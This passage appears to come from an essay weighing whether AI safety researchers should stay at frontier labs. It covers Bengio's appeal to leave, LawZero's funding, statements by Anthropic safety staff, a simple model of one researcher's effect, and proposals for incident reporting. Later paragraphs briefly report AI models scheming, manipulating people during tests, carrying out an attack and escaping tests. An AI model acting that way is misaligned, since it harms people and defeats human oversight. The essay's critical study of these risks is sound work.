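Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had long played down the danger because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and that he had told himself others would fix the problem in time.

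Bengio accepted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he objected that safety work at a company sometimes serves its main goal of releasing the next model, and does too little to slow the race. He rejected the companies' claim that each must win because it is the only responsible one. He also quoted Coxon's remark that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying only to make their own part of it safe.

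Bengio had jobs to offer at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025 that aims to build AI that won't scheme against people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, enough to employ researchers for a combined 360 years or so at $550,000 a year each, if none of the money went to computing power. He therefore had an interest in the answer, but he could also offer people somewhere to work, which critics of the companies often can't.

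Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic had answered Coxon a month before Bengio wrote, and neither defended the race. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believed, and he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were the most worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

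Both men kept their jobs, at least in the short term, so Anthropic tolerates a good deal of public criticism from its safety staff. Their posts give clearer reasons for being afraid than for staying. Someone who thinks the company has no adequate plan could reasonably stay to find one, or could decide that working there makes the lack of a plan look less serious than it is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the right choice depends on how hard the safety problem is. He considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks Anthropic looks good if care and competent management can solve the problem, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if they can't.

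The usual defence of staying, that somebody worse would take the job, is strongest when one person leaves. Anthropic can replace one pretraining researcher within months, but not several hundred at once, because no company has that many experienced candidates. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. If most of them had threatened to leave together, they would have had far more power than Coxon had alone. But they would have had to agree on their demands, and many may want a slower race without wanting to give up their jobs.

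### How to tell whether company safety staff make AI safer

Part of the dispute is about a quantity that nobody has measured, the effect of one more safety researcher on the date when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose N people work on safety worldwide and dangerous AI will arrive in T years. One more researcher at a company adds T years of safety work. If the same person's work brings the date forward by d years, each of the others loses d years. The field gains only if

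T > N × d, or d < T ÷ N.

With 600 researchers and five years left, the limit is 5 ÷ 600 of a year, or about three days. If access to the best models makes the newcomer three times as productive, the limit rises to about nine days. Most individuals probably don't change the date by that much, since a company can usually find someone else to do the part of their work that improves its products. The inventors of a method like the one behind ChatGPT might have changed it by far more. The calculation also treats every year of research as equally useful, although a year with nearly dangerous models to study could be as useful as several earlier ones.

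Companies could provide better evidence of safety staff's influence by recording each time these staff asked for a delay, another test or a change to a model, and what managers then decided. If managers usually agreed only when the request barely affected the company's plans, the staff would have less influence than their number suggests. OpenAI's cancelled model would count as evidence of influence if safety staff, rather than the publicity about Hugging Face, caused the cancellation. Companies could also report the share of computing power that safety teams used each year, which would show whether they kept promises like the one to Leike's team.

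In 2024 OpenAI lost about half of its AGI safety researchers, some of them to Anthropic. If such researchers prevent accidents, OpenAI should since have had more or worse ones than Anthropic. OpenAI's agents did carry out the more serious attack in 2026, while Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet during tests. But Benton, who had worked on Anthropic's safety team, thought Anthropic had avoided anything as bad partly through luck. Two companies and a handful of incidents are too few to separate the effect of staff from the companies' other differences.

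Data on more incidents would make the comparison stronger, if every company had to report them in the same way. Benton asks for strict reporting of accidents and near-misses, and for independent checks that companies follow their own safety plans. An assessor could then compare how often each company's models escape their tests before and after its safety team grows or shrinks, adjusting for how widely the company uses them. A company that looks harder for near-misses will find more of them, so a better safety team could at first make its record look worse.
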